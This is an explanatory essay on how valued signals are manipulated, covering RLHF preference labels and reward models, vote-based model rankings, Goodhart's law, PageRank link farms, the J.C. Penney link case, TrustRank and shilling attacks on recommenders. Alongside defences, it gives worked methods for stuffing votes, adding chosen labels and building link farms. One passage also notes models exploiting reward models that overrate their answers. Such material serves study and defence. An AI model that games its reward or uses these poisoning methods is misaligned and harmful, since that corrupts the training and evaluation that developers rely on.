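# How training data and reward signals for AI are manipulated once they are worth money

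## How ratings, votes and labels steer AI systems, and why people pay to change them

AI developers train and evaluate their systems using records of what people do, such as linking to a web page, giving a kettle four stars, citing a paper, upvoting a post or picking the better of two chatbot answers. Computer systems count these acts as evidence of quality. A record is a training signal when developers use it to change a model, either by choosing the model's data or by rewarding and penalising its outputs, and an evaluation signal when they use it to score or rank a finished model. A single vote between two chatbot answers can be both, because it can raise one model in a public ranking and later become part of another model's training data.

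Most of these signals began as by-products of ordinary behaviour, and they were informative largely because few people had a reason to distort them. Once a signal determines who gets customers, research funding or pay, some of the people who stand to gain fake it, buy it, or arrange for it to come out in their favour.

### From a click to a changed model

A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, which its developers often select partly by using human signals such as votes. To train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, OpenAI collected web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three "karma", a score that rises with other users' upvotes. Reddit users could therefore slightly influence the model's training data by upvoting a post, even if they had never heard of language models.

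Training on text alone does not make a model answer well, and nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good poem. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore describes people's preferences between answers as a proxy signal, a stand-in for a goal that developers cannot specify directly. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject, Lambert gives an example from February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT with GPT-4o each answered the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A person who clicks on one of the poems produces a preference label, which consists of the request, the two answers and a record of which one the person chose. The label does not show why they chose it, or whether they read the poems carefully or at all.

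The developer next trains a second model, called a reward model, on many such labels. It takes a request and an answer and returns a number, and training adjusts it until winning answers tend to score higher than losing ones. Then the chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers can collect all the labels beforehand or, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, keep collecting them while the model changes. In the second case, an early label also influences which answers later annotators compare.

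The goldfish click therefore affects far more than one poem. Good labels are slow and expensive to collect, so each one stands in for many judgments that nobody made, and small leanings in the labels can become larger in the reward models trained on them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as constant as they could. They compared the reward models' choices with the majority view of three human judges on 100 pairs of answers for each feature. The models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and for vagueness. Yet the training labels favoured jargon only slightly. In a sample of 2,500, when only one of the two answers had jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the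 time.

That is a correlation, and other things in the data could have produced it. Stronger evidence came when the team added labels in which the exaggerated answer lost and trained the reward models further. Their average disagreement with the human majority fell to 32.5%. Nobody in this study was trying to cheat, but a cheat would use the same method of adding labels chosen for their effect.

RLHF combines the labels of people who disagree. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats this as an election whose voting rule few developers chose on purpose. It draws on a 2024 proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the standard way of fitting a reward model to a mixed group of annotators acts like a Borda count, which scores each option by its average rank. Suppose five annotators rank three answers, with two points for a first place and one for a second. Three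 annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Answer B wins by seven points to six, although a majority prefers A. If two of A's supporters falsely put B last, B drops to five points and A wins. An and Du list among the method's weaknesses that contributors who understand the rule can shape the result through their labels and through the comparisons they choose to provide.

### Ranking by votes

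Choices between pairs can also rank whole models, as on the public site Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a single strength score. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is about 2.718. With strengths of 2 and 1, the chance that A wins is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap between the strengths matters: 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Reward models normally rest on the same formula, with the scores of two answers to one request in place of the strengths of two competitors.

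In practice, strengths are estimated from votes. For two competitors, the best estimate of the gap is the natural logarithm of A's wins divided by B's. If A wins 73 votes out of 100, the gap is 0.99. Adding 20 false votes for B, which one person could cast in an afternoon, shrinks it to 0.44. Adding the same 20 votes to a contest that stands at 7,300 to 2,700 shrinks the gap only from 0.995 to 0.987. A large number of honest votes therefore protects a rating, but the protection is weak for new or obscure competitors, which have few votes, and where the leaders are so close that a change in the third decimal place reorders them.

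### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known name for the general problem, Goodhart's law, comes from British monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), which the economist Charles Goodhart first presented in Sydney in 1975, looks back on the troubled years after the UK changed its approach to monetary control in 1971. Central banks had begun to target some measure of the money supply as a step towards controlling inflation, and each tended to pick the measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that had become targets. Goodhart's law originally stated that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

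The first-person entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) calls Goodhart's original remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The entry names two incentives that help explain why a measure fails once it becomes a target. People under a target have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet it. The authority that set the target also wants to report success, so it may hold back when it notices manipulation. The authority's incentive deserves more attention than it gets, because the owner of a rating system is often the only party able to catch the cheats.

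The version most people quote came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is catchier than the original but a little too strong, since many measures still carry some information after they become targets.

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, proposed a similar law at about the same time, and arguably earlier. It holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell's evidence was mostly anecdotal but well chosen. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought they were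 right, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific questions on it. As a result, the test lost its value as a measure and the teaching got worse.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

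"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms, and only some of them require an adversary. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, describing them in terms of a "regulator" who has a goal G but can observe only a measure M.

Regressional Goodhart comes from statistical noise. If the measure M equals the goal G plus random error, picking the highest M also favors lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a competitor who scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better than average. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.

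Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure breaks its link to the goal. The standard example in reward modelling is answer length, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no more informative.

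*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. Bought ratings seem likely to produce such gaps, since a buyer can add thousands of them to one product while most products have none.

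The fourth mechanism is adversarial Goodhart, in which another party with its own goals causes the failure. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. In the first, the regulator offers the other party nothing. The regulator's measure is M = G + X, where X is something irrelevant that also raises the score, and the other party ties its own aim to X. Suppose a developer wants informative posts for a training set and keeps those with many upvotes, but jokes also attract upvotes. An advertiser who wants its product in the training set can write the product into funny posts. It doesn't need to buy votes or lie, because readers upvote the jokes and the developer's filter then keeps the posts.

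The second kind is the cobra effect, named after a story in which the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. (Manheim and Garrabrant describe the story as "supposed".) In this kind, the other party cares about the measure only because the regulator rewards it. That party then looks for a cause of high scores that the regulator overlooked or assumed was fixed. For star ratings, one such cause is money paid to reviewers. These payments are close to zero when a platform first averages its customers' ratings, so the platform can ignore them, but they grow once a high average increases sales.

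*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses "adversarial Goodhart" differently, for a model that actively manipulates its own reward, and describes the models of 2022 as too weak to do it. A model can exploit its reward even when every label is honest, because training can find answers that the reward model overrates. When people manipulate the signal, they tamper with the data the reward model learns from or with the votes that rank the finished product. A better reward model helps prevent exploitation by the model but can make human tampering more harmful, because it reproduces false labels more faithfully. The cases that follow concern manipulation by people and firms.

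### Gaming, deceit and real improvement

A higher score does not prove manipulation, because a restaurant can get better reviews by hiring a better cook. It can also pay for reviews and serve the same food. Much conduct falls between these two and breaks no rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own many books. If an admissions office used this finding, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, which means using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but bring an advantage that nobody intended.

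"Strategic Classification" models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Contestant sees the rule and may change their own features, at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes only if the cost is less than 2, the gain from being accepted instead of rejected. Jury must account for these changes when choosing the rule.

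Suppose that Jury wants to accept households with at least 100 books and that each extra book costs 0.05 on the same scale. Nobody will buy 40 books, because they would cost 2, which is all that acceptance is worth. Jury can therefore set the bar at 139. A household with 100 books will buy 39 more and get in, while a household with 99 would need 40 and won't buy any. The rule sorts applicants perfectly, but qualified households with fewer than 139 books have to buy useless books to get in.

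Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for learning nearly optimal rules from examples for a broad class of costs like this one, which depend in a simple way on where you start and where you end up. For costs in general, they prove that even coming close to the best rule is computationally intractable (NP-hard). They also tried the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was inaccurate. They consider the usual alternative, keeping the rule secret, fragile because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from who gets accepted.

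The model doesn't distinguish real improvement from gaming, though. Jury's accuracy depends on what applicants were like before they reacted, so a family that buys books and reads them counts the same as one that stores them unread in the attic. Disputes over real rating systems are often entirely about this difference. A workable test is whether quality rose about as much as the score. This is often hard to apply, because the score was adopted in the first place because there was no better measure of quality.

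### When manipulation pays

Hardt's Contestant pays for the change and nothing else. Someone who buys votes also runs the risk of getting caught. Manipulation pays, in expectation, when

value of the gained position > (price per unit × units needed) + (chance of being caught × loss if caught)

In an invented example, a higher place in a ranking is worth $50,000 to a firm and takes 1,000 false votes at $1 each. Exposure would cost the firm $200,000 in lost business and penalties, and the chance of exposure is 10%. The expected cost of cheating is therefore $1,000 plus $20,000, which leaves an expected profit of $29,000. If the chance of exposure rises to 30%, the expected cost becomes $61,000 and the firm can expect to lose $11,000. The firm breaks even when the chance of exposure is 24.5%.

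In this example the price of a vote hardly matters. At a 10% risk, a vote would have to cost $30 before the scheme stopped being profitable, so modestly better detection achieves far more than doubling or tripling the price. But detection does little to deter someone with almost nothing to lose, such as an anonymous seller who can open a new shop the next day. Only the price of fake votes and the number needed can deter such a seller, so defenders have to make each false signal expensive or give it less weight.

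The condition is crude because it assumes that cheats keep the $50,000 even when they are caught. If getting caught also wipes out the gain, the break-even risk falls to 19.6%. The condition also assumes that people know the odds, though most do not, and that the value of a position is fixed, though it depends on what rivals do. A firm whose competitors all buy votes may pay just to keep its position.

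### Four routes

The most direct way to manipulate a signal is to fake it. One party runs many accounts or web pages, and the system counts them as independent. Computer scientists call these fake identities Sybils. They are cheap, and a single operation can produce thousands, but their common origin tends to leave traces, such as accounts that all open in the same week and praise the same product.

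Buying ratings or votes from real people costs more per unit than faking them, but it is harder to detect. A customer who gets a refund in return for a five-star review has a real account, history and purchase. The refund is the only evidence that the review was bought, and the seller can pay it where the platform cannot see. People also began buying web links after Google's PageRank started to treat a link as a vote for the page it points to.

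A third method is to publish only the favourable signals, without falsifying any. Suppose a developer scores ten equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best result. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 10 points, the published score will on average be about 15 points too high. This deliberately exploits regressional Goodhart, and outsiders can detect it only if they learn how many versions the developer scored.

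The last route is to shape genuine behaviour. A developer can tune a chatbot towards whatever its raters like, including flattery and tidy lists, or choose when it asks for a rating. No record is false, so there is little to detect and often no rule to enforce, and the risk term in the condition is close to zero. Some of this is good service. An app that asks for a rating just after the user has won a game gets real opinions, and they are more favourable than those it would have got after a loss.

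## Paid and artificial links in web search

Links between web pages were among the first of these signals to be bought and sold. Early search engines ranked pages largely by the words on them, so a page's owner could easily manipulate the ranking by adding popular search terms, even in invisible text. Google, which Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded in 1998, also looked at which other pages linked to a page. Links seemed harder to fake because someone else had to choose to link to the page.

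### PageRank as a random surfer

Page, Brin and two colleagues at Stanford described their method in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), where they compared it to an idealised surfer who wanders the web for ever. At each step the surfer does one of two things. With probability c, usually 0.85, they click a random link on the current page. Otherwise they get bored and jump to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time that the surfer spends there in the long run. On a web of N pages,

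PageRank of A = (1 − c)/N + c × (the sum, over all pages B that link to A, of PageRank of B ÷ number of links on B)

The first term comes from the random jumps and gives every page at least 0.15/N, even if nothing links to it. The second term comes from clicks. If B has a PageRank of 10/N and five links, it passes 0.85 × (10/N)/5, or 1.7/N, through each. With fifty links, it would pass only 0.17/N through each. So a link adds the most PageRank when it comes from a high-ranking page with few other links.

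The definition is circular, since B's score depends on the scores of the pages that link to B. A computer therefore starts by giving all pages equal scores, then applies the equation repeatedly until the scores settle.

The inventors anticipated cheating. In a personalised version, the bored surfer always jumps back to a page chosen for a particular user, so other pages score well only if chains of links lead to them from that page. Page and colleagues called this version "virtually immune" to commercial manipulation, because a page could rise only by getting a link from an important page or from many unimportant ones. A firm could still buy links on important sites, but they thought this was "well under control since it costs money". They also considered a compromise in which the surfer jumps to the home page of any web server, but admitted that someone could game it by setting up many servers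 that all point to one site.

One reason given for expecting PageRank to resist manipulation was that buying links costs money, and that reason now looks weak. In January 1998, PageRank was a university project and a high rank earned almost nothing, so almost any price was enough to deter buyers.

### The arithmetic of a link farm

With uniform jumps, a cheat can raise a page's rank without buying links. Every new page receives 0.15/N from the jumps and can pass most of it on through a link, so the cheat can create new pages that link to the one being promoted.

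Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best way to use such pages. A spammer owns one target page and k "boosting" pages, which exist only to raise the target's rank. The target's score is highest when every boosting page links to the target and to nothing else, and the target links back to some or all of the boosting pages and to nothing else. If no outside page links to this farm, the target's PageRank is

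(ck + 1) / ((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85 and k = 100, the target's score is 86/(1.85N), or about 46.5/N. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15/N, so the farm multiplies the target's score by about 310.

The target's links back to the boosting pages raise its score from 12.9/N to about 46.5/N. If its links led away from the farm for good, the target would get only 0.15/N from random jumps and 12.75/N from the hundred boosting pages. With the links back, a surfer on the target has an 85% chance of clicking through to a boosting page and then an 85% chance of clicking back. The surfer therefore has a 72% chance of returning in two clicks, so each arrival produces 3.6 visits on average and the score is 3.6 times higher.

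Two spammers with farms of this size can raise both targets' scores by linking the targets to each other and deleting the targets' links back to the boosting pages. A surfer who reaches either target then moves back and forth between the two, with a 15% chance at each step of getting bored and leaving. Each arrival therefore produces 6.7 visits to the pair, instead of 3.6 visits to one target. Because both targets receive arrivals, each scores 12.9 × 6.7/N, or about 86/N.

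Each farm has 101 pages and a total PageRank of 101/N, both before and after the alliance. The alliance moves some of that PageRank from the boosting pages to the targets. In each separate farm, the boosting pages have 54.5/N, which is no use to the spammer because nobody is supposed to visit them. In the alliance, they have only the 15/N that they get from random jumps, and the rest goes to the targets. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina attribute the gain to better "housekeeping".

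Both partners gain even when their farms differ in size, though the smaller one gains far more. If a farm with 100 boosting pages joins one with 1,000, the smaller farm's target rises from 46.5/N to about 437/N and the larger farm's from 460/N to about 499/N. Larger alliances don't always benefit every member. In an example with ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages, every farm gained when all the targets linked to each other, but when the targets linked in a ring, the largest farm did worse than it would have done alone. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggest that its owner might leave the alliance, drop some pages, or charge the other members for staying.

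Their formulas also show why a spammer who can produce pages cheaply might still pay for a link on a real site. A page with a PageRank of 3,000/N and twenty outgoing links passes as much PageRank to a target as 1,000 boosting pages would. It also has real content and readers, so it is harder to recognise as part of a scheme.

Farms are often easier to spot. Software builds many of the large ones, and it tends to give an improbable number of pages exactly the same number of links. A more general test calculates each site's PageRank twice, first normally and then with the random jumps restricted to sites known to be legitimate. If a site loses most of its score in the second calculation, the score probably came from a farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina tried this on the search engine AltaVista's August 2003 index, which covered 31 million sites. The test flagged about 25,000 sites, and roughly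 95% of them were targets of very large farms. That percentage doesn't measure how many farms the test missed. Spammers can also accept a slightly lower rank in exchange for an irregular layout that is harder to detect, and bloggers who often cite one another can look much like an alliance.

### J.C. Penney's links

The best-known case of artificial links involved the American department store chain J.C. Penney. In February 2011 *The New York Times* investigated why the store came first on Google for so many of the things it sold. The newspaper asked a search specialist, Doug Pierce, to examine the store's incoming links, and he found thousands of apparently unrelated sites that linked to it, many of which seemed to contain nothing but links. Vanessa Fox, who had earlier built Google's service for website owners, reviewed the evidence in Search Engine Land's *New York Times Exposes J.C. Penney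 Link Scheme That Causes Plummeting Rankings*.

One Penney page sold comforter sets, a kind of bedding, and 774 pages linked to it. Some of those pages were about unrelated subjects such as music teams, piano players for hire and car modification, yet the clickable words in their links closely described the bedding. The links arrived in two bursts, just before the holiday seasons of 2009 and 2010. The unrelated subjects and the timing suggest that the links were artificial.

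The newspaper took its findings to Matt Cutts, the head of Google's anti-spam team, who confirmed that the links broke the company's guidelines. Penney ranked first for "living room furniture" at seven on a Wednesday evening and 68th by nine, according to The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney's Google search secrets* (2011). For Samsonite carry-on luggage, it fell from first to 78th. Cutts wrote that Google's algorithms had started to work and that its staff had also taken "manual action", meaning a person had lowered the site's rankings. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, still ranked Penney second for comforter sets when Fox checked.

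Penney replied that it had known nothing about the links. It dismissed its search consultants, SearchDex, and promised to have the links removed. It also said it was disappointed with Google's decision and would keep working to retain its high position in unpaid results. A spokesperson played down the value of that position by pointing out that only 7% of the site's traffic came from unpaid search.

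That figure probably understates what was at stake, because people who look up a sofa online may buy it in a shop. The Drum also cites a study by Chitika, an advertising network, which found that the first result received 34% of Google's traffic on average, about twice the share of the second. Penney held first place during the most valuable shopping weeks of the year and lost it in February, so the penalty did not affect any profit it had already made from those weeks.

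It is less certain who arranged the links. Search Engine Land calls a paid link network the most likely explanation, and Fox says she does not know whether SearchDex was involved. More generally, she says, consultants and their clients face different risks. A consultant who buys links can show quick results, collect the fee and move on, while the client is left with the penalty. Some of the companies that contacted Fox after losing their rankings said they would have to close if the traffic did not return. Even a large penalty may therefore not deter the consultant, who chooses the method.

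### Ignoring a link or punishing the site

Search engines have responded to suspected paid or artificial links either by not counting them or by lowering the rank of the sites they point to. Each method has a serious drawback.

Anyone could write a small program that left comments with links on thousands of blogs, and so use the blogs' PageRank to raise a site's ranking without paying for the links. In the *Proceedings of the First International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (2005), Mishne, Carmel and Lempel describe a remedy that Google, Yahoo and MSN Search had just announced. Blog software could add a "nofollow" tag to links in comments so that the search engines would not count them as votes.

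Many bloggers disliked the tag because they feared that it would weaken honest links between blogs and that site owners would misuse it. Yahoo's search blog had not adopted it when the three researchers wrote their paper. The researchers proposed comparing the words of a blog post with those of each comment and of the page the comment linked to, since a comment promoting an adult site under a holiday diary uses very different language. Pages about piano players that link to pages about bedding show the same mismatch.

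Nofollow later became a way to sell links without breaking Google's rules. Those rules treat a link as spam if somebody created it mainly to manipulate rankings. They cover large-scale link swaps, links that software places automatically, keyword-stuffed links in forum comments, and links bought with money, goods or free products. A site may sell links as advertising if it marks them as "nofollow" or, since 2019, as "sponsored". Also in 2019, Google began to treat these tags as hints rather than commands, so it may count a marked link.

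Google took the second course in April 2012 with Penguin, a change to its ranking system that lowered the rank of sites that appeared to have built artificial links. Google said that the change noticeably affected about 3% of searches in English. Its staff could also impose penalties by hand, as they had with Penney. A site under a manual penalty can clean up its links, explain what happened and ask for a review. Google removed the carmaker BMW's German site entirely in 2006 but later restored it. Fox warns that recovery is not certain, and a site that returns may not regain its old rank, because that rank depended on the artificial links.

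Penalizing sites for bought links deters cheating much better than ignoring the links does. If Google merely ignores a bought link, the buyer loses only its price, and can cheaply buy a hundred in the hope that one or two will count. But a site's owner does not control who links to it, so if bad links lower a site's rank, anyone can buy them and point them at a competitor. The pattern of links that exposed Penney would look much the same if a rival had paid for it, and Google would have to guess the buyer's motive from the links alone. Mishne and colleagues had already noticed that many online shops have both genuine and spam links pointing to them, so a search engine cannot simply sort sites into honest and dishonest ones.

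Google first dealt with this by releasing a tool in October 2012 that let site owners "disavow" links, or list the ones Google should disregard. Innocent owners now had to watch for links they had never asked for. Sites that Penguin had demoted also couldn't recover until Google next ran it, and one wait lasted almost two years. In September 2016 Google made Penguin run continuously and changed it so that it mainly discounted bad links instead of demoting the sites they pointed to. Google has since used machine learning to find both sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on. It tells most owners that they don't need the disavow tool.

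Discounting artificial links makes them much less useful for attacking rivals, but it also removes most of the automatic deterrent against using them. Reviewers can still penalize a site manually when they think its owner is responsible for the links. Outsiders can't easily tell how often attacks on rivals succeed, because a site can fall in the rankings for many reasons and its owner has an incentive to blame a competitor.

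Website owners who believe Google demoted them unfairly have rarely won in American courts. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a suit that Search King brought after Google cut its PageRank score. Search King's business placed advertising links on other people's sites and priced them by PageRank. The court held that a PageRank is an opinion about a site's importance and that the First Amendment protects it. In 2017 a federal court in Florida ruled for Google against e-ventures, a publisher whose websites Google had removed as spam. Website owners in the United States therefore have to appeal mostly to Google, which also writes the rules and keeps most of the evidence.

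### Trusted seeds

A search engine can avoid much of this guesswork by not counting the links from every new page. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) starts from the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, so a link from a good page is evidence of quality. Linking to a good page is not, because bad pages often do that too.

TrustRank first picks a small number of sites that are likely to be useful starting points, and an expert inspects them. Those that pass become the seeds. Next, it divides among the seeds all the trust that random jumps would otherwise give to every page. Finally, trust flows along links by the PageRank equation. Each link multiplies it by a factor below one, and each page divides its trust among its links, on the theory that somebody who links to hundreds of pages has probably not checked them all. If two seeds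 each have a trust of 1, and one has two links and the other has three, a page that both link to gets 1/2 + 1/3, or 5/6, before multiplying by the factor.

Under this method, even a link farm with a million pages scores zero unless a trusted page links to it, because its boosting pages no longer receive anything from the jumps. Gyöngyi and colleagues tested the method on AltaVista's 31 million sites with fewer than 200 seeds. They checked samples from different levels of the ranking by hand and found that good sites tended to stay near the top while most spam moved down.

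Spammers can still gain trust from reputable sites, however. They can post links on a respectable message board that nobody moderates. They can also set up what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot, a site that offers something useful, such as copies of software manuals, but hides links to spam pages. When honest people link to the manuals, trust passes from their sites through the honey pot to the spam. Or a spammer can take over the expired web address of a former seed site. All of these methods take more effort than adding pages to a link farm.

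### Why a rule that treats everyone alike cannot work

TrustRank gives some sites a privilege because of who they are. Some unequal treatment of this kind, though it may seem unfair, is unavoidable if a reputation system is to be sybilproof, meaning that nobody can do better by creating fake identities. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves this for rules that use a network of links or ratings to give each participant a reputation score. Such a rule is symmetric, as Jonathan Traupman explains, if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on which participant has which label. The theorem is that no symmetric rule is sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everybody the same score.

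The proof can be illustrated with a web of 1,000 sites, where a newspaper ranks first and a small shop ranks 900th. The shop's owner builds 1,000 fake sites that link to one another exactly as the real ones do, so every real site has a fake twin in an identical position. A symmetric rule must therefore give the fake newspaper the same score as the real one. The shop's owner now controls a site that is tied for first place.

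No bedding retailer would copy the real web to increase sales, and the theorem does not establish how much a successful attack must cost. But ordinary PageRank is symmetric, and the link farm shows that a hundred pages can be enough to greatly change its scores.

Trusted seeds defeat the copying trick because the search engine gives trust to particular sites that an expert has inspected. Copying a seed's links doesn't give the spammer's page the seed's status, so no trust enters the copied web and every page in it scores zero.

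Some systems with seeds are still not sybilproof. Suppose a spammer's page in TrustRank receives one unit of trust through a genuine link. If the page links only to other people's sites and none of that trust comes back, its score stays at one. If it links only to a single fake page that links straight back, the trust circulates as it does in a farm, and the score rises to 3.6. More fake pages don't raise it further, so TrustRank limits the reward for fake pages but doesn't remove it.

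Some asymmetric rules do remove it. Traupman mentions a scheme by Feldman and colleagues that uses maximum flow. Each link is like a pipe of limited width, and a site's reputation is like the amount of water that can reach it from a trusted source. A spammer can add any number of pipes among their own fake sites, but all the water must still come through the pipes from honest sites, which the fakes cannot widen. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks, and proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for resisting the most profitable attacks.

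### What newcomers pay

Using seeds to counter fake pages shifts much of the harm onto honest sites that few people have heard of. Under TrustRank, an excellent new site scores zero, as a spam site does, until a trusted site links to it. A site in a small field may have to wait longer because few seeds are likely to be near it in the link graph.

Wu, Goel and Davison showed in *Topical TrustRank* that this bias follows from the mathematics. A site's overall trust score is an average of the scores it would get from each topic's seeds alone, weighted by the number of seeds in each topic. If 90 seeds are about sport and 10 are about image processing, sport has nine times the weight. A spammer who fools one sports site may therefore get a page ranked above an honest one on image processing. When they ran TrustRank on about 65 million pages crawled in 2001, with seeds from a public web directory,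 the topics with the most seeds dominated the top 50.

The proposed remedy is to calculate a separate trust score for each topic and then add the scores. In a small example with eight pages, one topic has a single seed and another has two. Under ordinary TrustRank, a page one click from the single seed scores 0.060, while a page two clicks from the nearest seed scores 0.085. With separate topics, the first page scores 0.173 and the second 0.152. At best, the method reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by 43.1% compared with TrustRank. Somebody still has to choose the topics and seeds, and a new site still needs a link from one of the trusted communities.

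Newcomers face much the same problem wherever people can easily change identities. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a large population whose members meet at random, can cooperate or cheat, and can change their names whenever they like. Cheats can return as newcomers, so established members have to treat newcomers badly enough to deter this. Newcomers must accept that treatment until they have built a reputation. This is wasteful, because most of them may be honest. But Friedman and Resnick proved that, when players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement in their model can sustain much more cooperation.

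The solution is to give each person one free identity that they cannot replace. Friedman and Resnick showed how to do this with standard cryptography, according to the survey of such defences in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026). The survey also covers "pseudonym parties", where people prove in person that they are separate human beings. It also includes an older result by John Douceur that, under realistic conditions, fake identities cannot be ruled out unless a central authority vouches for each identity.

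The web has no such authority for its sites, and a firm can register as many addresses as it will pay for. A good new shop therefore has to earn its first trusted links slowly, while link sellers offer to supply them within a week. The longer a search engine makes new sites wait, the more those links are worth to buyers, including shops that deserve to rank well.

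## Fake product reviews and star ratings

Online shops show customers the average star rating, and they also feed the individual ratings into a recommender system, a program that chooses which products to show each customer. A false rating can therefore mislead people who never open the reviews page.

### How a recommender learns from stars

The classic method, collaborative filtering, assumes that people whose tastes agreed in the past will agree again. To predict how a customer called Ana would rate a fan, it looks for customers whose ratings resemble hers and checks what they gave the fan. One version, user-user filtering, calculates

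predicted rating = Ana's average rating + (the sum, over similar customers, of similarity × (their rating of the fan − their own average rating)) ÷ (the sum of the similarities)

Similarity here is the correlation between two customers' ratings, which is 1 if the ratings rise and fall together and −1 if they move in opposite directions. The system can ignore customers with a negative score. Subtracting each customer's average rating corrects for people who give everything five stars.

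In this invented shop, Ana has not yet rated the fan or the heater:

| Customer | Kettle | Toaster | Blender | Fan | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Cara | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Dan | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Fake 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Without the fakes, Ben and Cara each have a similarity of 1 with Ana, and the system ignores Dan, whose similarity is −1. Everyone's average rating is 3. The system predicts that Ana would give the fan 3 + (1 + 1)/2, or 4 stars, and the heater 2, so the shop recommends the fan.

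Then the heater's maker opens two fake customer accounts. It doesn't need to know that Ana exists, because it can use the average ratings the shop displays, which are 3.75 for the kettle, 2.25 for the toaster and 3 for the blender. It rounds these and rates the products 4, 2 and 3 from both accounts, which gives each account a similarity of 1 with Ana. It also uses both accounts to give the heater 5 stars and the fan 1. Ana's predicted rating drops to 2.5 for the fan and rises to 3.5 for the heater, so she now sees the heater.

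### The first shilling experiments

Lam and Riedl (2004) tried this on a much larger scale in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*. They used about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, their research group's film recommendation site. They then added 25, 50 or 100 fake users, or shills, who rated every film. The cruder shills gave random ratings around the site's overall average, while the better-informed ones rated each film close to its own average. In the attacks meant to promote films, all the shills gave the top score to 22 target films.

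Before the attack, user-user filtering put an average of 0.57 target films in each user's top 40 recommendations. That average rose to about 11.5 with 100 better-informed shills, and to about 7.9 with only 25, a third of one per cent of all users.

Item-item filtering, which looks for similar films instead of similar people, resisted manipulation much better. Even the strongest promotion put an average of fewer than one target film in each user's top 40. But when the cruder shills gave target films the lowest score to bury them, the system recommended those films over three times as often, a result Lam and Riedl could not fully explain.

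An operator who watched only the system's overall accuracy could easily have missed the attacks, because the average prediction error never rose by more than 0.023 stars. The number of ratings would have made these particular shills easy to catch, since each rated 3,404 films and few real people rate that many. Films with few ratings were the easiest to promote under user-user filtering. Lam and Riedl suggested giving new films initial ratings from critics or trusted volunteers, which resembles the use of trusted seeds in web search. One MovieLens user was convinced that people were already shilling new films there, but the researchers looked hard and found no sign of it.

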